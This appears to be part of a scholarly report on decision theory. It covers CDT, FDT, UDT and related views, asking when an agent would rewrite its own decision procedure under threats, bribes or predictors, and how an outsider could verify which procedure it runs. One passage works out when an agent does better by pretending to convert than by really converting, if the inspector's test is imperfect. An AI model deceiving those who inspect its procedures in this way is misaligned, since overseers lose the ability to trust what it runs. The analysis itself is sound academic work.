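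*Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, an earlier version of the puzzle, describes UDT's answer as much more counterintuitive here than in other cases. One commenter replied that the theories maximise from different standpoints, before and after the agent learns of the match, and that only intuition can settle which standpoint to prefer. If so, how often an agent should refuse threats depends partly on a choice of standpoint that can't be settled by facts about threateners.

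### Whether refusing is rational

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz describes a man whose secret would ruin him if it became public. He can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and he is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing, because someone who would refuse probably wouldn't have been threatened. Schwarz finds this irrelevant, because the victim has already been threatened and can't change that.

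With such a small demand, refusing is a good policy only if the blackmailer hardly ever makes mistakes. Suppose ruin is as bad for the victim as losing $500,000. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens one refuser in a million, a refuser loses 50 cents on average and a payer loses $1. If he mistakenly threatens one in 100,000, the refuser loses $5 on average, and UDT recommends paying. But these calculations won't satisfy Schwarz, who objects to choosing by the average result for a type of agent when the agent already knows it is the exception.

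Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also questions the claim that FDT agents do better, because this depends on how one measures success. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better, though those who refuse may do better over a lifetime because fewer people blackmail them. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should consider lifetime results, but these depend on the environment. If someone gives good options to CDT agents and only bad ones to FDT agents, the engineer should not build an FDT agent.

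Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to problems whose outcomes depend only on what an agent does or would do. This excludes Schwarz's hostile environment and any reward or penalty for running a particular procedure. Their claim still covers ordinary blackmail, where the blackmailer cares only whether the victim would pay. Yudkowsky would reply to this case as he did to Joyce's Rachel in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, by saying that if a disposition to refuse leaves people better off, a person need only refuse. Schwarz can agree that an engineer should build in such a disposition and still deny that the victim should refuse.

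He also argues that FDT considers more than the effects of the agent's own disposition. Suppose a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would still value existing. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man might never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have them and be miserable. FDT also requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output that it doesn't give. Schwarz knows of no good account of how to assign probabilities under an impossible supposition, and Dai had left much the same gap in UDT.

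Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others and is too proud to give in to blackmail. Like MacIntosh's proposal, this changes the agent's desires but not its decision rule. In the model above, the agent loses 30 by complying and 100 by refusing, so it refuses only if its dislike of submitting outweighs the difference of 70. If the penalty is 1,000, that dislike must exceed 970. A fixed amount of pride therefore deters only threats up to a certain size, but a longer-lasting dislike of giving in to any threat could do better.

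Schmied offers a reading that both sides might find easier to accept. Everyone agrees that a person who could bind himself in advance to refuse blackmail should often do so. Since nobody can foresee every case, he might now make one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. He will then act much as FDT recommends, without having to believe that refusing is rational when the threat arrives. Decision theory would then cover which act is rational, and a separate theory of commitment would cover how people can bind themselves to act otherwise.

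Keeping the commitment can be disastrous. In a case based on one by the philosopher William MacAskill, a predictor has left two transparent boxes, and the agent must take one. Taking the right-hand box means hours of cleaning. The left-hand box is empty if the predictor expected the agent to take it, and otherwise contains a bomb that would burn the agent to death. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent can see a bomb on the left. In advance, the agent may have preferred a tiny risk of death to almost certainly having to clean. If it did, and it keeps its commitment, it takes the left-hand box and dies.

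On this reading, the theories are close to Parfit's view that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. Schmied does not think this reading is the whole truth. He thinks the proponents are right to call the costly act correct but explain it badly. The dispute makes no practical difference to a threatener, because threatening someone who refuses out of loyalty to a commitment is as unprofitable as threatening someone who thinks refusal is rational.

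### Why the same policy accepts offers

Now suppose the outsider offers a reward of 40 for a rewrite that loses the agent 30. Accepting gains an agent 10 and refusing gains it nothing, whether he makes the offer to everyone or only to agents that would accept. Refusing is not better at any value of the fraction f, because refusing an offer doesn't prevent a loss.

An updateless agent may require a large reward to replace its theory, because the replacement could attract threats that the present theory deters. With f at 0.1, the agent lost an average of 30 per potential threatener by complying and 10 by refusing. If it expects to meet five more potential threateners and the replacement would comply with each, the difference of 20 per threatener raises the minimum reward it would accept by 100. A reward above the new minimum would still persuade it.

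An agent may also refuse a low offer to get a better one. If the outsider would pay up to 90 for the rewrite, an agent known to accept anything over 30 may be offered 31, while one known to refuse anything under 60 may get 60. This bargaining raises the price, but the outsider can still buy the rewrite.

Some apparent offers are threats. An outsider might take 50 from the agent and promise to return it if the agent rewrites itself. If he took it only because he expected the agent to agree, a policy of refusing would have protected the agent. But if he offers 40 that the agent could not have had otherwise, and rewriting itself would lose the agent 30 in total, UDT recommends accepting.

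## 2010 to 2019: rewards for the procedure rather than the choice

In a LessWrong contributor's example, a mother offers to buy lunch if her child comes to feel revulsion at eating animals. The contributor says the child can easily judge how good or bad that change would be, because being a vegetarian is much the same from one day to the next, most people know roughly what it involves, and they don't value their appetite for meat for its own sake.

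Other changes are objectionable in themselves. The same writer would refuse to acquire a desire to kill people, even if God promised to intervene before it led to anything. An agent can account for this by assigning utility to its own mental states, so that its dislike of a change increases the incentive it would need to switch.

Requests that affect the agent's system for rewriting itself are harder to handle, because the order of the offers can matter. Suppose the mother makes the child three offers. One is for becoming a vegetarian and another is for coming to enjoy skydiving, and each would leave him 15 better off after allowing for the drawbacks of the change. He gains 30 from these two in either order, because they barely affect each other. The third offer gives him 20 for giving up the ability to rewrite himself. If it comes last, he can accept all three and gain 50. If it comes first,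 he should refuse it, because he would gain 20 but lose the chance to gain 30 later.

The value of adopting a new procedure, V(T′), therefore depends on which later offers the new procedure could accept. A child who doesn't know what his mother will ask for next can only guess this value. The writer thought it was not too hard to find the best kind of algorithm for any one such problem, but wanted a general rule for all of them, like the one decision theory gives for ordinary choices.

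### Judging a theory only by its decisions

Some causal decision theorists see Newcomb's predictor as the same sort of patron as the mother. They think he is bribing people to give up their rationality, just as a superintelligence would be if it gave a million dollars to anyone who believed that the sky is green.

Yudkowsky answered this comparison in 2010, when he set out timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT that also treats an agent's choice as determining what the agent's copies do. He distinguished an agent's decision from the "ritual of cognition" that produces it. Newcomb's predictor rewards one-boxing whatever the ritual, so an agent can qualify by following TDT or EDT, by keeping a promise to its grandmother, or by taking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, since "one" comes before "two". Yudkowsky claimed superiority for TDT only on fair problems, where the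 payoffs depend only on what an agent decides or would decide. He called these problems decision-determined.

The restriction is reasonable, because anyone can make a terrible theory look good by rewarding it by name. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post about cases where TDT seems to do badly, imagines a predictor who gives $1,000 to followers of "Alphabetic Decision Theory" and tortures everybody else for a year. Alphabetical choosers do best in that world, but we learn nothing from their success about how to choose.

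But the restriction also excludes the incentives this report is about, so a proof that TDT does best on every fair problem wouldn't show what a TDT agent does when someone offers to pay it for running EDT. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he was asking which theory is best, not which agents an outsider can bribe, but an agent can still face an unfair problem and have to respond to it. Another commenter supposes that CDT agents receive $1 billion for turning up to Newcomb's problem. A TDT agent can't do as well as a CDT agent there, but it should still do the best it can and leave with $1,000,000 rather than $1,000.

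If the TDT agent can rewrite itself, it may be able to collect the billion by becoming a CDT agent. Whether the problem is fair then depends on the outsider's exact terms. He might pay for the act of switching to CDT, which rewards a decision, or he might pay everyone who is running CDT when he looks, including an agent that has always run CDT and decided nothing. This distinction matters for ranking theories, but the TDT agent compares the reward with its switching price in either case.

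### Success that does not generalise

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) defends judging theories by their results and tries to say which results should count. He compares the decision theorist to a scientist testing a drug. In Newcomb's problem, the scientist can study acts while holding the prediction fixed, and she will find that taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. Or she can study theories by letting each kind of agent face the predictor from the start, and she will find that theories that recommend one-boxing make people richer. Greene thinks much of the dispute over the problem is about which experiment to run.

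The second experiment favours EDT over CDT, but he argues that this doesn't vindicate EDT, because its success does not generalise. Suppose that both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent then takes both, as a CDT agent does, and the predictor will usually have foreseen this. With a predictor who is right 99 times in 100, the average winnings are:

| Theory | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Average over both |
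|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | $500,500 |
| One-boxes in both cases | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |

The last column weights the two problems equally. In a world with only opaque boxes, EDT does as well as the third theory, so a theory's success in one world is weak evidence of its merits in others.

Greene excludes experiments whose rewards essentially refer to the theory that an agent uses. He calls these "theory-intensional" and the rest "theory-extensional". Newcomb's problem is theory-extensional, because the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, whatever theory leads to it. A case in which a demon kills everybody who uses CDT is theory-intensional, so the deaths don't count against CDT. Greene compares it to a flu trial in which someone poisons all the patients who receive the real drug. The patients on the placebo would do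 better, but that wouldn't show that the drug doesn't work.

The comparison is a good one, and it also shows why his rule can't protect a theory from bribery. A patient who knows about the poisoner should ask for the placebo, even if she is quite sure the drug is better. An agent threatened by the demon is in the same position. It needs to know how it will fare in the world where it expects to live, and it can't learn that from a properly run trial.

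Greene also excludes experiments in which the prediction came before the agent existed, because he thinks they measure whatever produced the agent and not its decision theory. By that standard, the earlier Retro Blackmail case is arguably a test of programmers, since the researcher bases the prediction on code that somebody else wrote. Greene suspects that no theory does best in all the experiments he allows, but he leaves the question open.

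### Problems built against one theory

*Problematic Problems for TDT* gives a reason to share Greene's suspicion. It begins with an openly unfair case called Discrimination. Box A holds $1,000. Box B is empty if the predictor detects that the agent is running TDT, and holds $1 million otherwise. A TDT agent can get at most $1,000, while a CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

In the next case, a predictor decides whether to fill box B without examining the agent who will choose. He truthfully announces that, before the agent came in, he simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. If the simulated agent took one box, he put $1 million in box B, and if it took both, he left B empty. Box A holds $1,000 as usual. A TDT agent reasons that the simulated agent will do whatever it does, so it takes one box and gets $1 million. A CDT agent works out that the simulated agent took one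 box and that B is therefore full, so it takes both and gets $1,001,000. If box A held nearly $1 million, the CDT agent would get almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

In the third case there are ten numbered boxes, and an agent may take only one. The predictor has simulated a TDT agent many times and put $1 million in the box it was least likely to take, choosing the lowest number if there was a tie. A TDT agent does best by choosing at random with equal probabilities. The money is then in box 1, and the agent has a 10% chance of getting it. Any other agent can follow this reasoning and take box 1.

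| Problem | TDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two boxes, TDT simulated | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Ten boxes, TDT simulated | 10% chance of $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The post discusses whether a TDT agent that expected the two-box problem would want to turn itself into a CDT agent. The answer depends on whether the predictor's simulation includes the chance to rewrite. If it does, TDT treats the simulated and real agents' choices about rewriting as one decision. Switching would make both agents take two boxes, so box B would be empty and the real agent would get $1,000 instead of $1 million. Its switching price is then $999,000. If the simulation begins after the chance to rewrite has passed, the simulated agent still takes one box and the real agent gains $1,000 by switching, so the price is −$1,000.

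The anti-Newcomb problem is the two-box case with UDT as the simulated theory, and it has the same payoffs of $1,000,000 for a UDT agent and $1,001,000 for a CDT agent. The predictor could instead simulate the correct decision theory, whatever that is. If that theory recommends taking one box, its follower gets $1,000,000 and an agent who takes both gets $1,000 more. If it recommends taking both, box B is empty and its follower gets only $1,000, but no other agent can get more. So a follower of the correct theory can avoid being outperformed, but only by giving up $999,000. Someone who wants the richest possible agent and someone who wants an agent that no other agent outperforms will disagree about which theory is correct.

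### A construction that works against any procedure

Cases like these can be built against any procedure that always settles on one of two boxes, not just TDT. A predictor runs the procedure on a description of this very problem, sees which box it takes, and puts $100 in the other. An agent using that procedure gets nothing, but an agent following one of the two simple rules "always take the left box" and "always take the right box" gets the $100.

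If the procedure chooses at random, the predictor can make it unlikely to find the money by using many boxes. Suppose there are n boxes and the procedure takes box i with probability pᵢ. The probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/n. The predictor puts the money in the box with the smallest probability, choosing the lowest-numbered box in a tie. The procedure then finds the money with probability at most 1/n, which is one in a thousand if there are a thousand boxes, while a rule that always takes that box finds it every time.

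A procedure might also try to simulate the predictor, who is simulating the procedure, and so on for ever. It then never takes a box and gets nothing, while an agent that just takes one may get something. Strictly, the predictor's target is a procedure rather than a theory, because a theory that permits either box doesn't determine which one its follower will take, and the predictor has to take into account how the follower breaks ties.

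*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) gives a general method for building such problems, as an argument against the idea that some theory does at least as well as every other in every fair problem. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) proves a related result about an observer's beliefs. Emma assigns a probability to each of the n boxes that Dan might choose. She becomes convinced that a predictor knows these probabilities and has filled the boxes so that the only good choice is the lowest-numbered box to which she gives a probability of 1/n or less. She must then believe, with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n (99% for a hundred boxes), that Dan will choose badly.

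The construction proves that for every procedure there is a problem in which some rival does better. It doesn't prove that a single problem defeats every procedure, or that a single rival beats all the others. Always taking the left box, for example, does badly against a predictor who targets that rule and puts the money on the right. A procedure can also lose without making a mistake. In the ten-box problem, no way of choosing would give a TDT agent more than a 10% chance of winning, and the agent doesn't pay anything it could have kept by walking away.

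The construction also fails to show that incentives can make any theory overwrite itself. Suppose the two options are rewriting and not rewriting, and the predictor rewards whichever one the procedure doesn't choose. The procedure misses the reward whether or not it rewrites itself, but missing it doesn't change what the procedure does. For example, a procedure with the crude rule of never altering itself would miss the reward every time and remain intact.

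### Whether two agents face the same problem

*Problematic Problems for TDT* presents the two-box and ten-box cases as fair, at least as fair as Newcomb's problem, because the boxes contain the same amounts whichever agent is choosing. Several commenters disagree. They point out that a CDT agent who hears the announcement knows it isn't the simulated agent, but a TDT agent can't know this, because the simulated agent hears the same announcement and reasons in the same way. The TDT agent lacks this information because of the kind of agent it is, not because of what it decides. The problem still looks fair by the letter of Yudkowsky's definition, so these commenters conclude that the definition misses a kind of unfairness.

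*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* raises the same issue in general form, as a question about when two decision problems are equivalent, and gives an answer that would invalidate its own first argument. One natural proposal is that agents face equivalent problems if each faces a predictor who simulated an agent of its own kind. The payoffs in the two-box case are then:

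| Theory the predictor simulated | TDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| CDT | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The CDT agent wins by $1,000 if both agents face a predictor who simulated TDT, but the TDT agent wins by $999,000 if each faces a simulation of its own theory. The proposal strengthens TDT's claim to be the superior theory, but it doesn't increase the agent's winnings. If every predictor simulates only TDT, a TDT agent still gets $1,000 less each time than a CDT agent facing the same predictor.

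One commenter describes a version that doesn't single out either theory. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent, and fills box B only if the simulated agent takes one box. A TDT agent still takes one box and gets $500,000 on average, while a CDT agent takes both and gets $1,000 more. If TDT agents reasoned like CDT agents, the simulated TDT agent would also take both boxes, so box B would always be empty and every agent would get $1,000. CDT agents thus do slightly better by free riding on TDT agents' one-boxing. Another commenter objects that CDT agents are still making a stupid mistake, which just loses them less money than usual.

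### A reward for disobeying one's theory now

All these predictors set up their rewards before the agent chooses. An outsider might instead reward an agent for going against its own theory in the choice it is making. Schwarz, the critic of FDT, described a desire with the same structure in *A desire that thwarts decision theory* (2019).

He starts by assuming that decision theory shouldn't dictate what people ultimately want. People may want wealth or wisdom, or to maximise expected utility, so presumably someone may want *not* to maximise expected utility. If this is the only thing she wants, and she knows it, every option arguably has the same expected utility. Whatever she chooses then maximises expected utility, so she can never get what she wants.

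The more troublesome case is someone who also likes apples. Say that an apple is worth 1 to her, a banana is worth nothing, and choosing an option that doesn't maximise expected utility is worth a further 10. She has to choose between an apple and a banana. If both have an expected utility, then the apple alone maximises it, or the banana alone does, or they tie. The values in each case are:

| Assumption about what maximises expected utility | Value of the apple | Value of the banana |
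|---|---|---|
| Only the apple | 1 | 10 |
| Only the banana | 11 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

The assumption in each row leads to a contradiction. If only the apple maximises expected utility, the banana earns the extra 10 and is better. If only the banana does, the apple earns the extra 10 and is better by 11. If they tie, neither earns the extra 10, and the apple is better by 1. Schwarz concludes that at least one of the options can't have a well-defined expected utility.

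He suspects that the desire need not be stronger than her other desires, although in this choice it must be worth at least as much as the apple. If the desire were worth only 0.5, the apple would be worth 1 and the banana 0.5, and she could take the apple without contradiction. But the weaker desire would cause the same trouble in a choice where less was at stake, such as between two apples of slightly different quality.

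The table stays the same if the desire is replaced with an outsider who pays 10 for any choice that fails to maximise expected utility when his payment is counted. An offer of 0.5 is too small to tempt the agent away from the apple, but an offer of 10, or even a million, leaves the agent without expected utilities to compare. So, as with Kavka's billionaire, the outsider can't solve his problem by paying more. He also can't say in advance when he would pay, because whether the agent has earned the money depends on a comparison that has no consistent answer.

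The outsider can fix the offer by naming the act. If he pays 10 for taking the banana, the agent takes it, but it is still maximising expected utility and so has not departed from the theory. He can instead pay the agent today to install a procedure that will choose badly tomorrow, which gives today's choice an ordinary switching price.

A theory that ignores rewards avoids the contradiction. Alphabetic Decision Theory recommends the apple however much anyone offers for disobeying it, so its follower takes the apple and forgoes the money. The paradox arises for expected utility theory because its recommendation depends on the reward, which in turn depends on what the theory recommends.

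### Checking which procedure an agent runs

The mother in the LessWrong example can tell when her child is lying. Most outsiders would need another way to tell whether an agent had really changed, and watching it choose is not enough. If someone pays agents to run EDT and tests them on twenty problems, an agent that has memorised the twenty answers and uses CDT for everything else will pass, just as an agent that runs EDT will.

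The outsider could ask to read the agent's program, but this also has limits. Under Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no general method can tell correctly, for every program, whether its behaviour (what it outputs for each input) has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that every program has or that none has.

One-boxing in Newcomb's problem is such a property. Suppose an inspector had a method for deciding whether any given program would take one box. To find out whether some other program eventually stops, he could build an agent that runs that program, ignores the result, and then takes one box. This agent takes one box if the other program stops, and never chooses anything if it runs forever, so he could learn which is true by inspecting the agent. He could do this for any program, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine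 whether programs stop.

A time limit on the agent's choices removes this obstacle in principle, because the inspector can run the program on every possible input. But there may be far too many inputs for this to be practical. If the agent's situation consists of a hundred yes-or-no facts, the inspector would have to try 2¹⁰⁰ situations, or about 10³⁰.

Even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour would not reveal its procedure, because one program may calculate expected utilities while another looks up the same answers in a table. Rice's theorem doesn't cover differences between programs that behave alike. Some of these differences are easy to check, such as whether a program contains a particular line of code. But no general method can determine, for every program, whether it ever runs that line.

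The outsider must also decide which differences between agents matter. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagines two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, identical except for a code comment that gives the program's name. If the predictor in the two-box problem reveals that he simulated Alice, Bob can tell that he is not the simulated agent, take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Alice has to take one box. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, each sees a copy of itself with a different name, and the commenter thinks they should cooperate. The post's writer worries that programs which distinguish themselves so finely would cooperate only with exact clones. An outsider who promises to pay "agents that run TDT" has to say whether Bob counts if his sample program is Alice.

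Verification can still be possible in a particular case. The limits apply to methods that must work on arbitrary programs, and the outsider can restrict which programs he accepts. He can write the replacement himself, watch the agent load it, and compare the loaded text with his own character by character. He can also insist on a program that comes with a proof of how it will behave. These restrictions leave him fewer replacements to choose from, and he still has to make sure that the program he inspected is the one in control.

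If his test is unreliable, the agent has to compare converting with pretending to convert. Suppose that converting lowers the agent's utility by 40 and pretending lowers it by 5, and that the test passes 90% of real converts and 60% of pretenders. With a reward of 100, converting is worth 90 − 40 = 50 and pretending is worth 60 − 5 = 55, so the agent pretends. Each additional unit of reward adds 0.9 to the value of converting and 0.6 to the value of pretending, so converting becomes better once the reward exceeds 35/0.3, or about 117. If the test passed only 20% of pretenders, a reward just over 50 would be enough. But if the test passes pretenders as often as real converts, pretending is better however large the reward is.

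## Since 2023: proofs that a theory would keep itself, and what they assume

An outsider who can tell real converts from pretenders still has to pay more than the agent expects to lose by converting. The agent estimates that loss by using its current theory to judge how well each theory would serve it. Skyrms asked in 1982 whether a decision rule would recommend itself. In 2023 Pettigrew made the question precise and calculated answers for about a dozen theories. His model leaves out predictors and anyone else who reacts to how an agent chooses. Two years later Abram Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport proved that certain updateless agents, which do allow for predictors, have no motive to rewrite themselves. Neither result covers an agent whom somebody pays to switch, but it is fairly easy to add a payment to each and see what changes.

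### Judging a theory by what it picks

Pettigrew's agent expects to choose between two options in a world that is in one of two states. Pettigrew writes the choice as (a, b; c, d), where the first option gives utility a in state 1 and b in state 2, and the second gives c and d. All four numbers lie between 0 and 1. The agent must settle on a decision theory before it knows the numbers.

One of his examples is a patient who has one of two illnesses and must choose between two medicines. With his utilities divided by ten to fit the scale, her choice is (0.9, 0.3; 0, 1), where each pair gives one medicine's utility if she has the first illness and if she has the second. She thinks there is a 40% chance that she has the first. The first medicine has an expected utility of 0.54 and the second 0.6, so expected utility theory picks the second. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best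 worst case, picks the first, because 0.3 is better than 0. Following expected utility theory therefore gets her 0 if she has the first illness and 1 if she has the second, while following maximin gets her 0.9 and 0.3.

Those are the two theories' scores for this one decision. To compare the theories overall, the agent assigns a probability to each decision it might face and uses its current theory to weigh the scores. If a theory permits both options, the agent also needs a probability of choosing each one.

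Philosophers more often attack a theory by finding a sequence of choices in which its followers are certain to lose out. Pettigrew (2025), in *Lecture 4*, gives an example with two bets on a tennis match. One bookmaker charges £1 for a bet that pays £3 if a player called Paolini wins, and another charges £1 for a bet that pays £3 if she loses. Someone who follows maximin rejects each bet because it could lose £1, although buying both would make a £1 profit whoever won.

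He doesn't think this is enough to condemn maximin, because a rule that does badly in one situation may make up for it in others. Suppose the second bookmaker is equally likely to offer another bet on Paolini to win. A very risk-averse agent will then prefer rejecting every bet to any other plan it could carry out, so by its own standard, missing out on the £1 was worth it. Pettigrew's test allows for this because the agent uses its own theory to weigh the bad situations against the good ones.

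### What expected utility theory would charge

The proof that expected utility theory passes the test is short. Pettigrew gives it for the version due to the statistician Leonard Savage, in which the state of the world is independent of what the agent chooses. Take any one decision. By definition, the option that maximises expected utility is at least as good, by the agent's probabilities, as the option a rival theory would pick. The same is true of every other decision the agent might face. The value of using a theory T is an average over those decisions:

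V(T) = Σ P(D) × EU(the option T picks in D)

where D runs over the possible decisions, and an integral replaces the sum if there are infinitely many. Expected utility theory gives the largest possible value for each D, so no theory can have a larger total. Ties don't matter, because tied options have the same expected utility.

This proof assumes that learning which decision it faces tells the agent nothing about the state of the world. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) shows that the result holds without this assumption, provided the agent updates its probabilities in the standard way. It also proves that a replacement is strictly worse, and so has a switching price above zero, if it has any chance of picking an option with lower expected utility. A replacement that is certain to choose equally well has a switching price of zero, so an expected utility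 maximiser would adopt it if offered a penny.

The following calculation adds payments, which neither paper considers. Suppose the agent expects to make a single decision. The two states are equally probable, and each of the four utilities is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The payment is certain, and its utility is added to that of the decision's outcome.

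The expected utilities of the two options are X = (a + b)/2 and Y = (c + d)/2, which both average 1/2. The gap between X and Y averages 7/30. The better option is above the midpoint of the two by half the gap, so an expected utility maximiser can expect 1/2 + 7/60 = 37/60. The same method gives the value of several replacements:

| Replacement | Expected utility | Switching price |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 36/60 | 1/60 (0.017) |
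| Expected utility theory, but certain of state 1 | 35/60 | 1/30 (0.033) |
| Choosing at random | 30/60 | 7/60 (0.117) |
| Always picking the worse option | 23/60 | 7/30 (0.233) |

A small incentive is enough to make an agent switch from expected utility theory to maximin, because the switch loses it only 1/60 on average. The two theories disagree in one decision in six, and in those decisions the options differ by 0.1 on average. The agent would lose twice as much by becoming certain of something it regards as a coin toss, even though its decision rule would stay the same.

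The reward needed to make the agent switch theories grows with the number of decisions it expects to face. If it expects a hundred and their utilities add up, it will want more than 1.7 to adopt maximin and more than 11.7 to choose at random. The reward must also be larger if the agent already knows which state it is in. It can then expect 2/3 from a single decision, so choosing at random would lower its expected utility by 1/6 instead of 7/60.

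### Theories that any certain payment would dislodge

Maximin also passes Pettigrew's test, but only because it ranks all theories equally. An agent with any theory might face the choice (0, b; 0, d) in state 1 and get 0, so every theory has the same worst case. An agent using maximin may therefore choose any theory, including one that always picks the worse option. Maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the highest possible payoff, passes for a similar reason, since an agent with any theory might face (1, b; 1, d) in state 1 and get 1. The Hurwicz criterion also passes, because it takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, which are the same for every theory.

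Pettigrew grants that passing the test is not very impressive for a rule this permissive. He therefore adds a clause to maximin that forbids an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The stricter rule also passes, and it doesn't permit the theory of always picking the worse option.

If switching also brings a guaranteed payment R, its worst case rises from 0 to R and its best case from 1 to 1 + R. Followers of maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz criterion must then all switch, however small R is and however bad the replacement. Pettigrew's extra clause makes no difference, because his stricter rule still forbids any option whose worst case is lower than another's. So these theories recommend themselves in his sense, but an outsider could still get their followers to abandon them for a tiny payment.

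The theories respond differently when the reward or penalty is uncertain. An agent using maximin ignores a promise that has any chance of being false, because its worst case after switching theories would still be 0. But it gives in to a threat that has any chance of being genuine, as long as switching would remove the danger. An agent using maximax will switch for a one-in-a-billion chance of a reward and ignores any penalty it might escape.

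### Theories whose followers would pay to leave

Pettigrew's main target is a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which lets a person give extra weight to bad outcomes. For an option with two possible outcomes, its value is

worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a coin toss for 3 or nothing is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the person would rather have 1 for certain.

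Pettigrew tested functions of the form r(p) = pᵐ. An exponent m above 1 makes the agent averse to risk, and one below 1 makes it fond of risk. With a 30% probability for state 1 and all four utilities again spread evenly between 0 and 1, he found:

| Agent's own exponent | Exponents it would rather use | Would it rather use expected utility theory (m = 1)? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | between 0.5 and 1.1 | Yes |
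| 0.7 | between 0.7 and 1.03 | Yes |
| 1.5 | between 1.05 and 1.5 | No |
| 2 | between 1.2 and 2 | No |

Each of these agents would pay something to become less extreme. The cautious ones wouldn't move all the way to expected utility theory in one step, but an agent that moved from an exponent of 2 to 1.5 would want to move further if it chose again. Under some other assumptions about which bets are likely to come up, an agent with an exponent of 2 would prefer to be even more cautious, with an exponent of 2.1.

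Pettigrew and colleagues later repeated the calculation for nine probabilities, fifteen exponents and twenty-five distributions of utilities. In every combination the agent preferred some other way of choosing to its own. They have not proved that this always happens, but they do argue against any theory that permits a pattern of choices described by the economist Maurice Allais.

Suppose a company has a 1 in 11 chance of going bust. A safe investment pays £1 million regardless, while a risky one pays £5 million if the company survives and nothing if it doesn't. An investor has an 11% chance of being offered this choice, and otherwise she receives £1 million. She has to leave instructions with her broker today. If she tells him to play safe, she is certain of £1 million. If she tells him to take the risk, she has a 1% chance of nothing, a 10% chance of £5 million and an 89% chance of £1 million.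 Many people prefer the certain £1 million.

If she would take the risk when facing the choice, she has told her broker to do what she wouldn't do herself. If she would play safe, the conflict can arise in a second case, where she receives nothing if the choice doesn't come up. Safe instructions now give her an 11% chance of £1 million, and risky ones a 10% chance of £5 million. Most people who preferred the certainty in the first case prefer the risk here. If she does too, she gives instructions that she wouldn't follow.

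Buchak's theory lets us quantify this. Suppose £1 million has utility 1 for the investor, £5 million has 2 and nothing has 0, with r(p) = p². Faced with the choice itself, she values the risky investment at (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 and the safe one at 1. But when she writes her instructions in the first case, she values taking the risk at 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901 and playing safe at 1. She would give up as much as 0.0099 in utility to have the broker play safe. If the offer then came up, she would value his safe choice at 0.65 less than the risky one.

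### Sets of probabilities

Other theories are for people who can't give a single probability, such as someone who can say only that Paolini's chance of winning is between 40% and 60%. A rule called E-admissibility lets that person choose any option that maximises expected utility for at least one probability in the range. Pettigrew at first reported that this rule and nearly all its rivals are self-undermining. The exception is the rule that uses the midpoint of the range as an ordinary probability, which is the same as expected utility theory.

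In their published article, Pettigrew and colleagues judge E-admissibility less harshly. They no longer find that the rule undermines itself outright, but they do find that it forbids some ways of following it. Suppose a bet that pays £1 if Paolini wins may be offered at 55p or at 45p. E-admissibility permits our bettor to buy or refuse at either price, but it doesn't permit a plan to buy at 55p and refuse at 45p. Buying at 55p makes sense only if the chance of a win is at least 55%, and refusing at 45p only if it is at most 45%. No single probability meets both conditions. For the same reason, the rule often forbids choosing at random whenever it permits both options.

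An agent with a range of probabilities can avoid trouble by picking one and using it for every decision. But it is then hard to say how she differs from an expected utility maximiser who was free to choose her probability, and Pettigrew and colleagues leave that question to the rule's defenders. A more cautious rule, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the range, does worse because, for some beliefs about which decisions are coming, the rule itself forbids every way of following it.

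A follower of E-admissibility has no single threshold below which she must refuse a reward for switching theories and above which she must accept it. If switching would lose her 0.1 under the most favourable probability in her range and 0.3 under the least favourable, she may accept or refuse a reward of 0.2. She must switch only if the reward is above 0.3.

### How much a failure proves

Pettigrew argues by reductio that a self-undermining theory can't be correct. If such a theory were correct about what is permissible, its verdict that using it is impermissible would also be correct. But it can't be irrational to choose by the true theory of rational choice, at least for an agent who can apply it without error and without using up any resources.

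Pettigrew may disagree less than he seems to with Parfit, who saw nothing wrong with a theory that told people to believe another one. Parfit's stranded driver loses because the stranger who stops for him can read his intentions. In Pettigrew's test, a theory's score depends only on the options it picks, so if the theory still recommends replacing itself, the reason can't be how other people respond to its followers' intentions.

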